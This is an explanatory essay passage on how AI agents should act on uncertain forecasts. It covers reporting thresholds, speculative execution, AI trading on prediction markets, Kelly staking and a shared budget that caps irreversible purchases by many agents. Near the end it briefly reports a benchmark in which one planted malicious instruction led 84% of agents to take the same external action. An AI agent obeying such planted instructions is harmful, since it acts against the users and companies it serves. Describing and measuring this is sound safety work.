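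An American threat assessment leader told Mother Jones that organisations often document a concern and then talk themselves out of reporting it because they fear making a wrongful report. Adding reviewers won't correct this if their managers apply the same threshold for reporting.

### Why one missed attack can't set the threshold

The case for a reporting threshold low enough to have caught the Tumbler Ridge attacker's account depends on how many other accounts looked similar in June 2025. We can't infer that number from the shooting itself. Suppose there were 50 such accounts, one of which belonged to a future attacker, and police can prevent one in five of the attacks they hear about. OpenAI would have to make 250 reports for each attack prevented, which many people would accept. If there were 50,000 such accounts and still only one future attacker, it would have to make 250,000 reports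 for each attack prevented.

The public also sees a biased sample of these decisions. A missed attack makes the news, but a user whom a company wrongly reports may tell nobody. If a report leads to help and the person never attacks anyone, the police may record a false alarm. A company that adjusts its reporting threshold after every known missed attack will therefore keep lowering it, even when the extra reports do more harm than good.

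To help it choose between its old criteria and the new, looser ones, OpenAI could apply both to the same set of past flagged accounts and count how many more people the new ones would report. Independent specialists could then assess a random sample of those extra cases without knowing what the users later did. Their judgements would show whether the new criteria mostly add people in serious trouble or people who were writing stories. They would not show how many attacks a report would have prevented, because attacks are too rare for a sample to contain many.

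## Limiting what agents can commit on a forecast

A company can't take back a report to the police about a user, but many of an agent's other early steps have no lasting effect if they prove wrong. Designers can therefore let an agent start work on weak evidence and set a further condition for committing money or changing anything outside the system. Bangladesh's two-stage flood trigger does this with aid. Three recent designs apply the idea to AI agents.

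### Starting the next step on a guess

An agent usually waits for each step to finish before it begins the next. A chess game between two AI agents can take an hour or more, and each player is idle while the other thinks. Ye, Ahuja and colleagues, in *Speculative Actions*, a paper from the machine-learning conference ICLR 2026, put that idle time to use:

1. The player whose turn it is sends the position to a slow, careful model.
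2. Meanwhile, the opponent asks a fast model for the three likeliest moves.
3. The opponent starts working out a reply to each of them.
4. When the real move arrives, the opponent keeps the matching reply and discards the others. If none matches, it starts again from the real position.

The slow model was GPT-5 at high reasoning effort, and the fast model was GPT-5 at low reasoning effort. With one guess per move, the fast model was right 31.3% of the time, which cut playing time by 11.8%. With three guesses per move, one of them was right 54.7% of the time, which cut playing time by 19.5%. These are averages over five runs of 30 steps.

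Perfect, instant guesses would at most halve the time. A correct guess lets the agent do two steps in the time of one, but the agent then has no waiting time in which to guess the third step, because the second is already under way. At 54.7% accuracy, the paper's formula gives a maximum time saving of about 35%. The actual saving was smaller because guessing takes time and some correct guesses led to positions that needed little thought.

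The agent also does analysis that it throws away. By the paper's formula, pursuing three different guesses at this accuracy takes more than two and a half times as much computation as ordinary play. Ye and colleagues did better by pursuing only guesses with an estimated chance above 50% of being right. This used less computation than always pursuing one guess and saved more time than always pursuing two.

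Ye and colleagues call the method lossless because the agent makes the same moves as it would have made without guessing. That is true only if wrong guesses have no lasting effects. In an online shop, for example, an agent can check whether an order qualifies for a return while the customer is still typing. The fast models correctly predicted between 22% and 38% of the software calls the agent would need. That is accurate enough for lookups, since a wrong one does almost no harm, but an agent that issued refunds on the same guesses would be wrong most of the time. The researchers therefore limit early steps to those the agent can reverse or repair. Even a lookup can have a lasting effect, such as when opening an email sends a read receipt.

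Another experiment accepted some loss from wrong guesses. A slow model adjusted a setting in the Linux operating system every 10 to 15 seconds, and a fast model adjusted it every second in between. The slow model's choice always replaced the fast one's. Before any tuning, the slowest 5% of requests took at least 103 milliseconds. Over a 20-second test, that figure averaged about 38 milliseconds with both models and 54 with the slow model alone. Users don't get back the time they lose to a bad setting, but each bad guess lasts only seconds.

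### Good forecasts and bad bets

A trader can't discard a losing bet the way a chess program can discard its analysis of a move its opponent never played. This makes betting on forecasts a harder test for an agent, and AI models have often failed it even as their forecasts have improved.

The forecasting platform Metaculus compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI bots. A score of zero means the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the professionals did better. The bots scored −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025 and −1.25 in spring 2026, on 99 questions (margin of error −4.87 to +2.37). In summer 2026 they scored −0.26, a gap that chance could easily explain (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*), though four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot. Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached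 parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reached a similar conclusion from a different set of questions.

To make money in a prediction market, a forecaster has to be more accurate than the market price. Traders buy contracts that pay $1 if an event happens, so a price of 50 cents implies a chance of about 50%. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a forum post, analysed the 527 forecasters that ForecastBench had tested by August. Of those with enough results to judge, 442 did worse than the market price they had been shown, and none clearly beat it after a correction for the number of tests.

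*Prediction Arena* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gave six AI models $10,000 each to trade on the American exchange Kalshi. After 57 days, all six had lost between 16.0% and 30.8%, so an agent that never traded would have come first. Poor forecasts, mostly of the weather, caused much of the loss. But Grok 4.20, which won the highest share of its settled bets (51.9%), finished behind GLM-4.7, which won 30.9%. Grok had been 15.5% ahead on 6 February, but five days later it lost 9% of its account in under six hours when several related bets went against it together. The rules limited each market to 15% of the account but set no combined limit for related markets.

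Betting too much can ruin even an accurate forecaster. Suppose an agent correctly gives a 60% chance to events that the market prices at 50 cents. It starts with $1,000 and makes 20 bets in a row, staking the same share of its money each time.

| Share staked on each bet | After 12 wins and 8 losses | After 11 wins and 9 losses |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | $184 | $46 |
| 20% | $1,496 | $997 |
| 5% | $1,191 | $1,078 |

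Suppose an agent makes 20 bets at even odds and estimates a 60% chance of winning each one, so it expects 12 wins. The Kelly bet, which makes money grow fastest in the long run if the probability is right, is 20% of the agent's current money each time. If the true chance is 55%, the typical result is 11 wins. With 11 wins, the agent roughly breaks even at the 20% stake but still makes a profit if it stakes a quarter as much.

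*When do prophets profit in prediction markets?* (2026) found something similar among real AI forecasters. One group was better calibrated and more accurate overall than another, yet lost more money. In *Foresight Arena*, Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026) object to judging forecasters by profit at all, because profit also depends on timing, bet size and appetite for risk. They prefer comparing each forecast's squared error with that of the market price. Xu et al. recommend reporting forecast scores and returns separately, along with trading costs and the return on a passive strategy.

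### A trading rule outside the model

In Prediction Arena, the language model both made the forecast and chose the bet. *Beyond Forecasting* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separates these tasks in a system called Raven-Agent. A language model supplies a probability, and ordinary software with fixed rules decides whether to bet and how much.

Let p be the forecast, q the market price and T the number of days until the market pays out. The software first calculates an expected monthly return:

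(p/q − 1) × 30/T

A contract that costs 50 cents and has a 60% chance of paying has an expected return of 20%. If it takes 60 days to pay out, that is 10% a month. A contract at the same price with a 55% chance returns only 10%, but if it pays out in ten days, that is 30% a month, so the software ranks it higher. It drops contracts below a minimum return, keeps the best four and stakes a quarter of the Kelly bet on each:

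¼ × (p − q)/(1 − q) × the money available

For the first contract this is 5%, as in the last row of the table. Other limits cap each trade, the total at risk, and the amount staked on contracts about the same event. The software also closes a position after a set loss and stops opening new ones if the account's total value falls too far. Wang and colleagues put these limits in code because models often did not follow the advice about risk in their instructions.

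The ranking favours forecasts that disagree most with the market, and those may be the worst ones. On 20 March 2026 the market gave oil a 65.4% chance of reaching $100 by the end of the month, and Raven-Agent's estimate was 18%. The full Kelly bet against oil reaching $100 would have been 72.5% of the account. A quarter of that bet would still have put 18.1% of the account, or $1,812 out of $10,000, on one forecast.

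Wang and colleagues tested the trading rule separately from the forecasts by replaying archived decisions from the exchange Polymarket. Every policy in the table used the same forecasts and prices.

| Policy | Trades | Total staked | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 on every contract that looks underpriced | 58 | $580 | −10.7% |
| The same contracts, with larger stakes on larger disagreements | 58 | $580 | −55.5% |
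| $10 only if the forecast exceeds the price by over 5 points | 48 | $480 | −9.3% |
| Raven-Agent's filters, $10 each | 42 | $420 | −4.7% |
| Raven-Agent's filters and stakes | 42 | $820 | +15.9% |

The second row shows how badly an agent can do when it trusts its boldest forecasts. Raven-Agent also stakes more on larger disagreements, but only after filtering out trades with stale data, low confidence or too few buyers and sellers. Wang and colleagues say the filters removed the most damaging forecasts.

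The profit in the last row is uncertain. The same 42 trades lost money at $10 each, so all of the profit came from the sizes of the stakes. The margin of error runs from 3.8% to 30.0%, but it was calculated as if the trades were independent, and contracts on related events can win or lose together. A larger test with 132 trades returned 5.9%, with a margin of error that included a loss. It used equal stakes, so it didn't test the stake sizing that had produced the profit.

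The forecasts were poor. Their average squared error was 0.329, whereas forecasting 50% every time gives 0.25. A rule that makes money from such forecasts may be very good at rejecting bad ones, or it may have been lucky. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov calculate that reliably detecting even a fairly clear advantage over the market takes about 350 resolved forecasts. The replay method is still valuable because developers who keep an agent's past forecasts can use it to compare rules without risking more money. It works less well when the agent's actions change the outcome, because the archive records only what followed the actions the agent took.

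### Fifty buyers and one price alert

Raven-Agent's limits protect one account from one agent, but a company with many agents also faces the risk that they may all make the same mistake at once. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) had ten AI agents bet on 50 questions in simulated markets. On average, 44% of the agents were wrong about a question. If their errors had been independent, all ten would have been wrong together about once in 3,700 questions, but they tended to be right or wrong as a group. By a standard formula, ten forecasters whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 are equivalent to only 1.8 independent ones, so agreement among them adds little evidence.

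Mohammadi and Bindschaedler (2026), in *The Irreversibility Budget*, simulate a company with 50 purchasing agents. Each may place orders of up to $50,000, and the company will accept $250,000 of exposure in a day, meaning money it couldn't recover by cancelling orders or getting refunds. Then a supplier's price jumps, and every agent concludes that it should buy now.

After the alert, the agents place about 125 orders on top of about 25 routine ones. At an average of roughly $16,000 each, the 150 orders total $2.4 million. The company can recover three-quarters of an order's value on average, so its exposure is about $600,000, or 2.4 times its limit. No agent has broken a rule, and a permission record that covered each agent's orders separately would not have helped either.

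The proposed remedy is a budget that all the agents share. Before an agent places an order, software outside its control estimates how much of the money would be lost for good and charges that amount to the budget. The estimate is a cautious 52% of the order's value, and the true figure exceeds it only one time in 20. A $15,000 order therefore uses $7,800, and the budget has room for about 32 such orders, worth $480,000 in total. Their average exposure is a quarter of that, or $120,000, less than half the company's limit.

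The software reserves the charge first, confirms it when the order goes through and releases it if the agent cancels. It checks the budgets of the agent, its team and the whole company in a single operation, so two agents can't both use the last of the money. An agent can't lower its charge by describing a final payment as refundable, because the software identifies the type of action from the tool and the request. If it doesn't recognise the type, it charges the highest rate that could apply.

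In 300 simulated runs, the shared budget always kept exposure within the limit, while checking each order separately never did. The difference grew with the number of agents. Separate checks kept exposure within the limit with ten agents, but let it reach 9.7 times the limit with 200 and 48 times with 1,000. Stopping all purchases once losses reached the limit worked almost as well as the budget if the company saw losses instantly. If it saw them late, exposure reached 2.2 times the limit because the agents had already sent the orders.

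The budget can fail to limit exposure if its estimates are wrong. Suppose the alert also makes orders harder to cancel, so that the company recovers 25% of their value instead of 75%. For a full budget of $480,000 in orders, the exposure would then be $360,000, but the account would show no breach. In the simulation, such a change broke the limit in 59% of runs. Raising the charges during the alert helped only if the software detected the change almost immediately. When detection took a tenth of the alert's duration, 39% of runs still broke the limit.

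No company has tried the system, and the researchers chose the simulation's prices and recovery rates themselves. They also looked for correlated behaviour in records of real AI agents on two public benchmarks. In one, a single malicious instruction planted in shared material led, on average, 84% of the agents that encountered it to take the same external action. That benchmark is designed to test such attacks, so the figure doesn't show how often ordinary news would lead agents to act the same way.

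### Undoing a message, a payment or a deletion

In programming, a compensating action is a step that makes up for an earlier one, though it rarely puts everything back as it was. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler trace compensating actions to a 1987 paper on databases by Garcia-Molina and Salem.

| Early action | Compensating action | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Send an email | Send a correction | The recipient has read the first email and may have acted on it |
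| Pay a supplier | Ask for a refund | Fees, or the whole sum if the supplier refuses |
| Delete a file | Restore a backup | Changes since the last backup are gone, and others may have worked without the file |

Delaying the final step of an action can make it more fully reversible. An agent can hold an email in the outbox for ten minutes, reserve an item before paying for it, or move a file to a recycling folder for a month before deleting it. Cancelling during that time leaves little or nothing to repair. This doesn't help with an urgent warning, which loses value with every minute of delay.

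The value of a compensating action depends on how likely it is to work. Suppose an agent expects an airline to cancel its user's flight and can buy a $1,000 seat on another airline, which would save the user $2,000 if the first flight is canceled. If the seat isn't refundable, the first section's formula gives a threshold of 50%. If the second airline instead grants 90% of refund requests and charges $20 for each refund, a false alarm costs $118 on average, and the threshold falls to about 11%.

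If thousands of agents buy spare seats because of the same forecast and then all ask for refunds, the airline may grant fewer of them. If it grants only half, a false alarm costs $510 and the threshold for buying rises from 11% to 34%. An agent still using the old threshold would buy far too readily. A shared account should therefore restore the budget only after the refund arrives, since the airline's refund policy doesn't guarantee payment.

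### What the limits cost

A limit on purchases makes the company miss good ones if the price alert is right. The shared budget allowed all the routine orders before the alert but only 14% of the orders the alert triggered, blocking about 107 orders worth $1.7 million. If buying early would have saved 10% of the price, the company missed savings of $170,000. If the alert was misleading and the company would have lost a quarter of the money, the budget saved it $430,000. On these figures, the limit saves money on average if the alert has more than a 28% chance of being misleading. A company that couldn't survive the larger loss might want the limit even if that chance is lower.

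Fixed caps similarly limit a single agent's profit. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a model that correctly estimates a 90% chance when the market price is 60 cents. The Kelly bet would be 75% of its account, but their rules allow 15%. That cap reduces profit when the model is right but preserves most of the account when it is wrong.

After the alert, the purchasing agents used up the budget, so even routine orders had to wait until the next period. An attacker could deliberately use up the budget to cause the same delay. Separate budgets for each team reduce the damage. When one team's agents went wrong in the simulation, capping that team at 60% of the total budget raised the share of another team's orders that went through from 48% to 89%.

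Simply enlarging the budget is riskier. With the budget doubled, exposure passed the company's limit in 33% of runs. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler also tried letting an approver authorise up to 50 extra actions in each period. This restored 93% of the orders after the alert and added $75,000 of exposure that the approver had knowingly accepted. But the simulation didn't include the time an approver needs to judge 50 requests, or the chance that the approver would believe the same misleading alert as the agents.
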